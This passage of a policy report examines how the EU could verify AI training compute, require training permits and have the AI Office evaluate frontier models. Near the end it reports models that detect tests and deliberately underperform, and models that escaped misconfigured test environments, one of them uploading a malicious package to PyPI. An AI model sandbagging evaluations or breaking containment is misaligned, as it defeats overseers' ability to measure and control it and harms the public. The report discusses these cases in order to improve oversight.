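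That limit would be far too high for the EU's purposes. The 20,000-chip cluster has a fifth of that capacity, yet it crosses the EU threshold in about 14.5 days. To cover every cluster that could reach 10^25 FLOP in 60 days at 40% utilisation, a register would have to include clusters of about 4,800 such chips or more. Erben and colleagues think the small number of organisations with suitable clusters makes a register easier to compile, but most clusters and chip sellers are outside the EU. Satellite images and other remote monitoring could reveal clusters missing from the register. These methods are intrusive, so they might be best kept as a last resort for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

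**Test results** give a clue to a model's training compute, wherever the training took place. A language model's skill at predicting text improves with training compute regularly enough that researchers can estimate the compute from the model's performance. The Commission could run the tests on any model it can access, without asking for confidential technical details. Erben and colleagues suggest using the tests for spot checks, for instance on models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold.

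The estimate assumes that developers train their models about equally efficiently. A developer with better data or methods can match the performance of a model that used much more compute. A developer can also do this by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the Commission doesn't count the larger model's training compute toward the small model's total. An unexpectedly strong model is therefore weak evidence of a false declaration. But if its results are good enough to arouse suspicion, the Commission may be able to designate it based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute.

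**Whistleblowers** may know what outside records don't show, such as whether a run took place or whether the declared figures match the company's internal ones. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues consider employees of both cloud companies and developers as potential whistleblowers, and leave open whether the directive protects them well enough. It may offer little protection to an engineer who works in California for an American company. The Commission also can't control whether or when anyone comes forward.

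### Energy and data-centre reports

A large cluster's electricity use is difficult to hide. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. The 20,000-chip cluster would use 480,000 a day, more than 130 times as much. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often such monitoring would lead to false alarms.

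The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report some energy data every year. Even a cluster of 4,800 chips would draw nearly ten times that much, so any EU site capable of the 60-day run should be in the data.

In practice, some reports will be missing. Jahangir (2026), in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*, discusses an investigation by the journalists' network Investigate Europe, which cited Commission data showing that a significant share of data center operators had not reported. A confidentiality clause that followed industry lobbying also lets companies keep the energy and water use of individual sites from the public. The clause is a problem for outside researchers, but the missing reports matter more to a regulator.

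Yearly energy totals also do little to distinguish training from other uses. A 20-megawatt cluster running all year would use about 175 million kilowatt-hours whether it trained one large model or answered users' questions.

More detailed records may follow. Mondaq's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* describes a draft delegated regulation that would require guarantees of origin, the certificates that show where electricity came from, to match consumption in 15-minute periods. Operators would then need meter readings at that interval, which would show any weeks of steady high load. But the readings would be collected for energy policy, and the AI Office would need a legal basis to obtain them.

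The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would have the Commission and member states collect data on available computing resources, data-centre capacity and expected demand. The data is meant to identify shortages and inform policy and investment decisions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). In the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission says it plans to build on an existing yearly monitoring exercise. The data could help officials identify sites that deserve a closer look, but would probably be too infrequent and too general to identify a training run.

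The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. If developers then did more of their training in the EU, European authorities could access more of the relevant records.

The proposal is still going through the legislative process. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet Parliament's final position (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). Their stated priorities are infrastructure, common standards for sovereign cloud services and investment in European capacity. Uuk reports that one of the two, Reinier van Lanschot, also joined the November open letter on verification. He would be well placed to propose using the new data to verify what providers declare, though there is no sign yet that he has.

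### What could inspectors and the chips themselves establish?

Ansari's feasibility study covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms, from cloud billing records to chips that stop working without a licence. Five are particularly relevant to checking a training run after it has started:

| Method | What it could establish | Main limitation | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a data centre has, and of what type | Labour-intensive, with no continuous monitoring | Usable now |
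| Chip registry | Who holds advanced chips, from manufacture to disposal | Doesn't show what the chips are doing | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | No working prototype | Needs research and development |
| Secure processing areas in chips | Whether a specified task ran as declared | Current versions on AI chips can't cover a job that spans many chips | Needs research and development |
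| Proof of training | Whether the declared process produced the model | Immature protocols | Needs research and development |

**On-site inspection** could confirm the number of chips, one of the inputs to the hardware-based estimate. The Commission can demand information from model providers and evaluate their models, but its powers over them don't expressly include entering a data centre. Inspectors would also need logs or other records to find out what the chips had been doing before the inspection.

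**On-chip metering** would address the problem more directly by counting operations on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but they were designed for debugging and offer little protection against manipulation because firmware can access them. Ansari would use them in the near term for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

One stronger design uses a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Another spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but engineers still have to build a working version and protect it from interference. Ansari argues that such hardware need only make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than impossible.

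**Secure processing areas** isolate a computation from the rest of the machine and produce a signed statement about what ran there. A developer could use one to prove a fact about its training without revealing the model or the data. The H100 chip has this feature, but the current version doesn't support jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

**Proof of training** works by repeating small parts of the run. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's parameters and records which data it used. An inspector picks a stretch between two saved copies, repeats the training with the same data and checks whether the result matches the second copy. Checking a few stretches takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. But the inspector has to handle the developer's parameters and data, so one proposal is to do the work on a computing cluster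 that both sides trust.

None of this is likely to help the Commission soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to pass before they were deployed widely enough. If work had started when the study appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. Many older chips without them could still be in use by then.

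## Could the EU require a permit before a large training run?

The EU could probably require a permit before a large training run, but only by passing a new law. The AI Act doesn't let the Commission forbid a training run before it starts, and it exempts research and development on models that aren't yet on the market. Lawmakers would have to justify a stricter rule even though most training happens outside Europe and there is no finished model to test at that stage.

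### Notification, registration and permission

The current rules require developers to notify the Commission of a training run above the compute threshold, but they can carry on without waiting for an answer. Registration puts a product or company on an official list. It can be required before going ahead, but the authority doesn't judge whether the plan is safe. Under a permit requirement, the run is unlawful until the authority approves it.

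*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the strictest version, approval regulation, which is how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls new medicines. The regulator makes a firm carry out tests and uses the results to decide what the firm may do next. An authority that granted permits on paperwork alone could still block a training run, but it would not require any tests.

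EU merger control falls between a notification and a full permit. Companies have to notify the Commission of a large merger and can't complete it until the Commission clears it. The first review normally takes up to 25 working days, and if the Commission misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. A training permit that worked this way could delay every large run by about five weeks but would stop only the ones that worried the Commission.

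A licence can cover the developer instead of the run, as a banking licence covers a bank. The company would then undergo one thorough examination and could start new runs without asking permission each time, so the authority would learn less about each one.

### How the idea developed

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might license the wide release of frontier models, and possibly their development too. They thought licences were justified only for the highest risks and might be excessive for the systems of 2023. They saw a case for regulating models before release because someone could steal or leak a model during development, and because companies use models internally long before the public can. Some models might never go on sale. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk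 assessment before each new training run.

A year later, Heim and Koessler (2024) made a case in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that makes permits harder to justify. They argue that the cruder a measure of risk is, the less the duties based on it should cost to comply with and the easier they should be to reverse. They would use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and evaluations to decide which safeguards each model needs. They accept some precautionary measures based on compute, provided developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also think stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

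*Certified Safe* (2024) contains a much more detailed procedure, based on US aircraft certification. A developer would need authorisation from a new federal agency to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a second approval to release it. Lawmakers could start with release approval and add training approval later, when models become more attractive to thieves.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a more gradual change. Governments would first require notification, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval of particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. To enforce this, governments would allow only developers who accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

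One recent proposal, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), concerns deployment rather than training. It sets out a score for deciding whether an AI system may operate in a particular place, for a given purpose and under given conditions. An AI system used in a hospital might then need approval even if it took very little compute to train.

The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. That is far from requiring a permit for individual training runs. Parliament also approved changes to the AI Act in 2026, but those listed in The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools* mostly delayed or simplified existing duties,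 and none introduced a training permit.

### A staged permit, step by step

The design in this table is an illustration assembled from several proposals, above all *Certified Safe*.

| Stage | Information the authority needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Compute plan, predicted capabilities, safeguards, security of the data centre | Approve, refuse or ask for changes |
| Training up to a set amount of compute | Chip-hours and utilisation so far | Let the run continue to the limit, or require a new application to exceed it |
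| Evaluation at checkpoints | Test results, compared with the predictions | Continue, strengthen safeguards or pause |
| Serious incident | Its cause, and whether the new model has the same weakness | Continue, add conditions, suspend or revoke |

Suppose a developer plans to use 100,000 of the chips from the earlier examples for 60 days at 40% utilisation. The run would take about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The limits and test scores below are invented.

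**The application** describes the architecture, the training data and the compute planned for each phase. The developer also predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, with a tolerance range for each prediction. For example, the developer might predict that the model will solve 30% to 40% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through the run and 50% to 60% at the end. The authority checks the reasoning behind these figures and whether the safeguards would still be adequate if the model turned out somewhat more capable than predicted.

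The predictions also determine how secure the data centre has to be. Belfield refers to a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The third level should stop criminal gangs, and the fifth should stop a capable state. No company met the third level when he wrote in 2024, so an authority that insisted on a high level could have stopped every large run at that time, whatever the developer's other safeguards.

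**The permit** might allow up to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a margin of about 10%, which would give the developer about six extra days. Because the Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, the authority could avoid disputes by also setting a limit in chip-hours, here about 160 million, and checking it against billing records. The authority would also have to monitor utilisation, because at 50% the same chip-hours would deliver 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

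The checkpoints could come every 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about every two weeks. At each one, the developer saves a copy of the model and tests it. If the model solves 36% of the hacking tasks at the halfway point, training continues. If it solves 48%, the developer has to revise its predictions. If it now forecasts 70% for the end of the run, the authority would probably require stronger safeguards, and could pause the run if it would have refused an application with that forecast. Another reason for a pause in *Certified Safe* is that the model already matches the best existing ones after a third of its training and is likely to improve much further.

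These rules give developers a reason to predict carefully, because they pay for unnecessary security if they forecast too high and risk a pause if they forecast too low. But the methods for predicting capabilities work best for general performance and can miss an ability that appears suddenly. An authority would therefore miss some warning signs if it allowed wide tolerance ranges, and would often interrupt harmless runs if it insisted on narrow ones.

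A serious incident might involve an older model while the same developer is training a new one. If a customer's faulty software caused the incident, the authority would have little reason to interfere with the training run. If the older model had escaped from a test environment that the developer was also using for the new one, the authority could suspend the run until the developer had repaired the environment. Banking offers a precedent, since EU supervisors can revoke a bank's authorisation under certain conditions, as Anderljung and colleagues note.

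### Would EU law allow it?

The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules to support the internal market. Such a law can have safety as an important aim, but it must also make trade between member states easier. In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising, partly because much of the ban did nothing to make trade easier.

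Supporters of a permit could argue that without an EU rule, member states would introduce different permits of their own. The EU can act before that happens only if it is likely, so the argument would be stronger if a few countries were already drafting laws. The argument would be weakest for models that a developer never intends to sell.

Medicines law is a useful precedent, because a company needs authorisation before it starts a clinical trial in the EU, long before it has anything to sell. Lawmakers based that rule on Article 114 and a treaty article on public health. A permit for training runs couldn't rely as easily on the health article, because many of the risks concern cyberattacks or loss of control.

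**National permits** would be legally doubtful. The AI Act's first recital says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. The Commission also has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for models. A government could reply that the Act has not harmonised the rules for training, because it exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. That argument could succeed, but it is weakened by the fact that a permit would also affect which models could later be sold across the EU. National security would be a safer legal basis, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states, but it would not justify a general permit for commercial training.

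**Runs outside the EU** would be the most important case. The Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) links this to conflicts with other legal systems. The EU couldn't stop a run in Texas, but it could keep the resulting model off its market. Some of its market rules already cover what companies do abroad. Model providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever they train their models, and a cosmetics company can't rely on animal tests done outside the EU to prove that a new product is safe.

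The difficulty is how to treat a developer that trains a model without a permit and decides a year later to sell it in Europe. A permanent ban would be harsh if the model passed every safety test. But if the developer could apply for a permit after training, the permit would become an approval for sale and no longer control training.

A court case over a permit requirement would probably depend on **proportionality**, which means the requirement would have to be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary. It would also restrict two freedoms in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of scientific research. The Court usually gives lawmakers a lot of leeway on complex technical questions, but a developer would argue that a permit is unnecessary because the Commission can already demand information, test models and keep them off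 the market.

The best answer is that these powers come too late for some harms. Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't help if someone stole it during training or it caused damage while the company was using it internally. A permit aimed at those dangers, with a high threshold and a short deadline for decisions, would be easier to defend than one for every model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Comparisons with medicines and nuclear material

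In the EU, a company can't sell a medicine without an authorisation. For many new medicines, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence and the Commission decides for the whole EU. This system is attractive because a company has to produce the evidence if it wants to earn anything. The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), argues that AI companies lack a similar motive, because rich firms can budget for fines. Drug companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since they will need its approval for their next product.

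According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works when the regulator can identify the product and the company, see that tests are taking place, and measure risks that are mostly known in advance, such as liver damage from a drug. Frontier AI meets the second condition fairly well because few companies can afford the largest runs. It meets the others less well because a model changes with each update, other companies modify it, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could cause harm.

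Timing is another problem for a training permit. Even the first clinical trial tests a substance that has already gone through laboratory and animal studies. Before a training run, the developer has only a plan and perhaps some smaller models. The comparison with medicines therefore supports approval before release much better than a permit before training.

Under nuclear safeguards, operators in the EU declare the design of their installations and keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors check whether any is missing. A declaration of training compute is harder to check, because a completed calculation leaves no material like uranium that inspectors can weigh and seal, and because the same chips can train a model one week and run one for customers the next.

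Safeguards also serve a different purpose from permits. They are meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A nuclear power plant still needs a separate licence to operate, and that licence is closer to a training permit. Belfield suggests borrowing one of the licence's requirements, the safety case, in which the operator gives a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. But engineers writing a safety case for a reactor know far more about how it can fail than developers know about an untrained model.

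A more concentrated supply chain gives AI regulators one advantage over nuclear regulators. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in the production of advanced chips. One of these companies, ASML, is based in the Netherlands and makes machines for chip factories. That gives Europe some influence over who can build chips, but little over who trains models with them.

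### Objections and replies

Delaying a run could be expensive. An estimate cited earlier puts training at 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, or roughly one dollar per chip-hour. At that rate, each day's pause in the 100,000-chip run would cost about $2.4 million if the chips stood idle. A 30-day review, the maximum for an American application to begin a clinical trial, would cost $72 million, half the cost of the run.

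Developers could avoid most of this by applying earlier or using the chips for other work in the meantime. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator and the developer also save time by agreeing on the release tests during training. This helps only if the standards are clear. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours limited government, complains that the White House's vetting of frontier models delayed releases without anyone knowing what made a model too dangerous or safe enough to release. The same complaint would apply to a training permit without published criteria.

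Large firms could benefit from a permit requirement because they can afford the lawyers and the paperwork. Anderljung and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Belfield answers that only a few very rich companies carry out frontier runs. However, a run at 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, which many start-ups can afford. Belfield's answer is more convincing at 10^26 FLOP, where a run would cost about $70 million.

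If the permit covers only runs on EU territory, there is a serious risk that developers will train elsewhere and sell the same models in Europe. That would undermine the Commission's plan to triple data-centre capacity. The EU is also trying to catch up in frontier AI, and in July 2026 the AI Office published advice from more than 100 experts on how to do it (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). Requiring a permit for any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, would remove the advantage of moving. Some companies might then launch late in Europe or not at all, so this approach works best if other large markets adopt similar rules.

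Compute is a weak proxy for danger, and requiring a permit would make the consequences of a bad measure more severe. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. Developers can also stay below the threshold by expanding existing models or reusing parts of them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

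The usual reply is that the regulator would use compute only to determine who has to apply, and would grant or refuse permits based on predictions and test results. This protects developers of harmless large models from a refusal, but they would still have to apply. It would miss dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers would never apply. *Certified Safe* would also let the regulator review somewhat smaller runs with unusual designs, but the regulator would first have to know about them.

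**The regulator's workload** depends heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold. Belfield expects 5 to 10 companies to carry out one or two frontier runs a year each, which would mean at most 20 applications. If each took four specialists six weeks, the authority would need about 11 full-time reviewers. A hundred applications would require about 55, not counting any checkpoint tests or appeals. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise may come to depend on the companies it supervises. The 60 members of the scientific panel could advise on difficult cases but couldn't replace permanent staff. On these assumptions, requiring a permit above 10^26 FLOP seems manageable, but requiring one above 10^25 FLOP probably doesn't.

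### How close do the current rules come?

Developers already notify the Commission about most of the runs that a permit would cover. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, which gives a developer a strong reason to listen to objections before spending $144 million on a run. However, the Commission can't order the developer to stop training, and it has to make the case against the model, whereas a permit would require the developer to make the case for going ahead.

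Companies that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They assess those risks during development and must report to the AI Office before release. This resembles the staged permit, except that the company itself decides whether to continue.

The smallest step towards a permit would be to add a waiting period to the notification duty. If lawmakers copied the 25 working days from merger control, developers would have to notify the Commission about five weeks before training. According to the timeline from Erben and colleagues, developers are typically still running small experiments at that point and may change their plans. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide which changes require a new notification and another wait.

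## What can the AI Office do when it evaluates a model?

The AI Office can test a model itself or have outside experts do so, and the Commission can demand the same access to the model as the provider's employees have. The Office can usually build on earlier evaluations, because providers of models with systemic risk must first evaluate their models themselves, and those that signed the Code of Practice also send the Office their results.

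### The provider's own tests

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article sets no minimum number of tests.

The Code's safety chapter, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific. During development, signatories run lighter tests, many of them automated, at points they choose in advance, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level. Before a model goes on the market, they carry out a full risk assessment, with evaluations that must meet a higher standard. The results must be accurate and reproducible by other researchers, and must give some indication of how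 the model behaves outside the test.

Testers also have to try as hard as a real attacker would. If criminals could connect a model to hacking tools and let it try a hundred times, a test that allows one attempt without tools would understate the danger. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model. A signatory doesn't need them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

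The provider writes a Model Report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. The report includes the test results, the scoring methods, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from the external evaluators.

If a model did something alarming in 2% of its test runs, there would be a 90% chance that five random examples included none of those runs. With about 150 examples, the chance of seeing at least one would rise from 10% to 95%. The provider is supposed to add any runs that matter for understanding a risk, but the Office can't tell from five random ones whether the provider left some out. The Code lets the Office ask for a larger sample, and it would be sensible to do so routinely for the most dangerous abilities.

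The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office may therefore read the test results three weeks after the public starts using the model.

Signatories have to repeat the assessment when something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the model safe enough. This could be further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better test method. If the provider itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, it is no riskier than a model already assessed, or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

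### From consultation to access

The Commission's own evaluations follow Article 92 of the Act and an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after enforcement began. If there are legal grounds for an evaluation, the AI Office first consults the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions no veto for the Board and no deadline for its opinion.

The Office can then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. This step is optional, but it could save a lot of work. If the provider has already run thorough hacking tests, the Office can repeat a few of them to check the results and spend the rest of its time on whatever the provider missed.

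Next, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. It has to state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines for refusing. Under European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the decision must also specify the technical means and conditions of access. The regulation lists several types, and the uses in this table are examples:

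| Type of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer's software would |
| Internal access | Use versions that the public can't, such as one with fewer safeguards |
| Source code | Check how filters and other software around the model work |
| Model weights (the learned parameters) | Run the model on separate machines, or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities |
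| Hosting infrastructure | Examine how the provider runs and protects the model |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state | See or change what the model is working with during a conversation |

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Testers need little more than an API to find out whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. They would need the weights, or a way to retrain the model on the provider's machines, to find out whether someone who stole the model could remove that refusal by retraining it.

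*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that testers need to understand a model's internals to find its hidden risks. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has "black-box" access. The regulation gives the Commission the means to get deeper access, though every additional type of access creates another way for the model to leak.

Providers must not impose constraints, technical or otherwise, that materially impede the evaluation. Speed limits are one example. If testers wanted an AI agent to attempt 50,000 half-hour hacking tasks, they could finish in 50 hours by running 500 at a time, but would need more than three months if the provider allowed only ten at a time. The Commission can prevent this by setting minimum performance requirements in its decision.

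The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well, or learn what the Commission suspects. But logs help a provider notice misuse or a break-in, so switching them off removes a safeguard while outsiders are using an unusually powerful version of the model. The regulation allows logging to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

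The regulation sets no standard deadline for access. A provider can ask for an extension before its deadline expires, and the Commission will consider whether the reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm the investigation.

### Independent experts

To find outside evaluators, the Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of suitable experts, from which it can choose without another selection procedure. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators, or hire experts through public procurement.

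To judge an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. It also has to consider contracts with any provider, including the one concerned, over at least the previous 12 months. If a firm tested a model for Anthropic in March, the Commission would have to consider that contract when deciding whether to appoint the firm to evaluate an OpenAI model in October.

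Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, which is probably wise. The Code requires providers to bring in external evaluators, so the organisations with the most experience of frontier models are likely to have worked for a provider recently. A strict ban would leave the Commission with people who had never tested a frontier model. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't define how large or recent a contract has to be before it matters.

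Appointed experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. The provider can object in writing if it thinks an expert lacks the necessary competence or independence. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the point. The regulation doesn't suspend the evaluation in the meantime, so a provider can't stop one simply by complaining about the experts. (The clause on ending an appointment refers to the wrong paragraph for these objections, but the meaning is clear enough.)

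These rules don't cover the evaluators whom providers hire under the Code. The AI Office planned a separate workshop for July 2026 on those evaluators' qualifications and independence. The invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), expressly left out experts appointed by the Commission.

### The Commission's testing capacity

Until recently, the EU depended on whatever access companies offered. OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without being offered access, while the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

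ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now has models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and agreed in principle in June to provide access, but didn't do so until September, a delay also noted in the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

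Clubic presents ENISA's tests as an early use of the AI Act's power to examine models. It attributes that power to Article 55, but the power is in Article 92, and Clubic mentions no decision under that article. The Commission hasn't said whether political pressure led to the agreement. The case therefore shows that ENISA can obtain a frontier model, but not whether the Commission can compel a reluctant provider to hand one over.

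The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment, which cites the German news site Heise. The Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments, but has given no details.

Running a model there would be relatively easy. At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 800 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of about a dozen H100 chips. Protecting the weights would be much harder, since a stolen copy of a model that finds software flaws would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. When journalists asked in May how the EU would secure its access, a Commission spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but didn't describe them.

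For expertise, the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. It has also hired contractors for particular risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.** The research organisation FAR.AI leads a consortium that will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), which will develop the biological tests, names SaferAI and GovAI among the other members.
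- **Cyberattacks.** The consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone are working with LNE, France's national testing laboratory. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* says Capgemini will develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand.

The tender notice in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act* calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Keeping tests private prevents developers from training models on the questions. But it also makes the tests harder for outside researchers to criticise, so a provider that gets a bad result may well dispute the method. The Commission would then have to reveal enough about the test to defend it without making it useless for evaluating the next model.

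### How much does a test result prove?

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, and rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If an agent does something dangerous in one session out of 1,000, testers who run 300 sessions have a 74% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Users of a popular product could run that many in minutes.

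A result also applies only to the version tested. If the provider gives the model a new tool or more computing time per answer the following week, the model may succeed at tasks it failed before.

Another problem is that some models behave differently when they detect a test. A model might detect that a company in the test has no history or that a task resembles a known benchmark, and then act more cautiously than usual or deliberately do badly. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

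This can badly distort the results. Suppose a model breaks its operator's rules in 10% of real sessions, but recognises 80% of tests and follows the rules in those. Testers would see violations in only 2% of tests. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but a model doesn't always reveal this in its answers or its written reasoning.

The version of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute counts it as a form of deception when a model detects a test and underperforms, and requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise this. Testers can make the task more realistic, retrain the model to bring out abilities that might be hidden, or examine its internal calculations for signs that it has detected the test. The last two methods require more access than an ordinary customer has, which is one of the best reasons for the Commission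 to ask for the model's weights or the power to modify the system state.

Realistic tests have their own risks. A convincing hacking test might need simulated software repositories, websites and other machines, and a mistake in the setup can let the model reach real ones. Clubic reports that four of Anthropic's models reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. The Commission's test environments will have to keep a model contained while being realistic enough that it can't distinguish them from real use.

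### What can an evaluation reveal about the training run?

An evaluation tests the finished model, or a saved version of it, so it provides only indirect evidence about how the provider trained it. Consider the 60-day run from the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. With access to the weights, testers could count the parameters themselves, but not the tokens. If the provider claimed to have used only 3.75 trillion, the calculation would give:

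6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.75 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

A provider might declare training compute just below the threshold when the true figure is 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The model would have the same number of parameters whether the declaration was true or false, and unexpectedly strong test results would be only weak evidence that it was false.

The Commission would need chip logs, data records and incident reports to establish what happened during training, and it would have to request them separately under Article 91. Access to the hosting infrastructure wouldn't necessarily help, because a provider may train a model in one data centre and run it in another.

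The Commission also can't simply send inspectors to a provider's premises. Neither Article 92, as amended in July 2026, nor the implementing regulation expressly gives it the power to enter them. The omission is significant because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly allows the Commission to inspect the premises of very large platforms.

The amendments may still matter for the AI systems that the Office now oversees. General EU market surveillance law allows authorities to enter business premises. If the Office can use that power for those systems, it could perhaps visit a company that builds a chatbot on its own model. The company could challenge the use of such a visit to investigate how the model was trained, since the Act has separate rules for models.

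**Embedded evaluators** could see more of the training as it happens. The AI Office plans an online workshop in January 2027 on this approach, which gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether this access should include training data, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. With such access, evaluators could compare what a provider declares with what its engineers are doing.

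The workshop will also cover who should assess the evaluators' qualifications, how long they should stay and when a provider may redact or delay their findings. These details will determine how independent the evaluators can be. Someone who works beside a provider's staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them, so the Office raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods.

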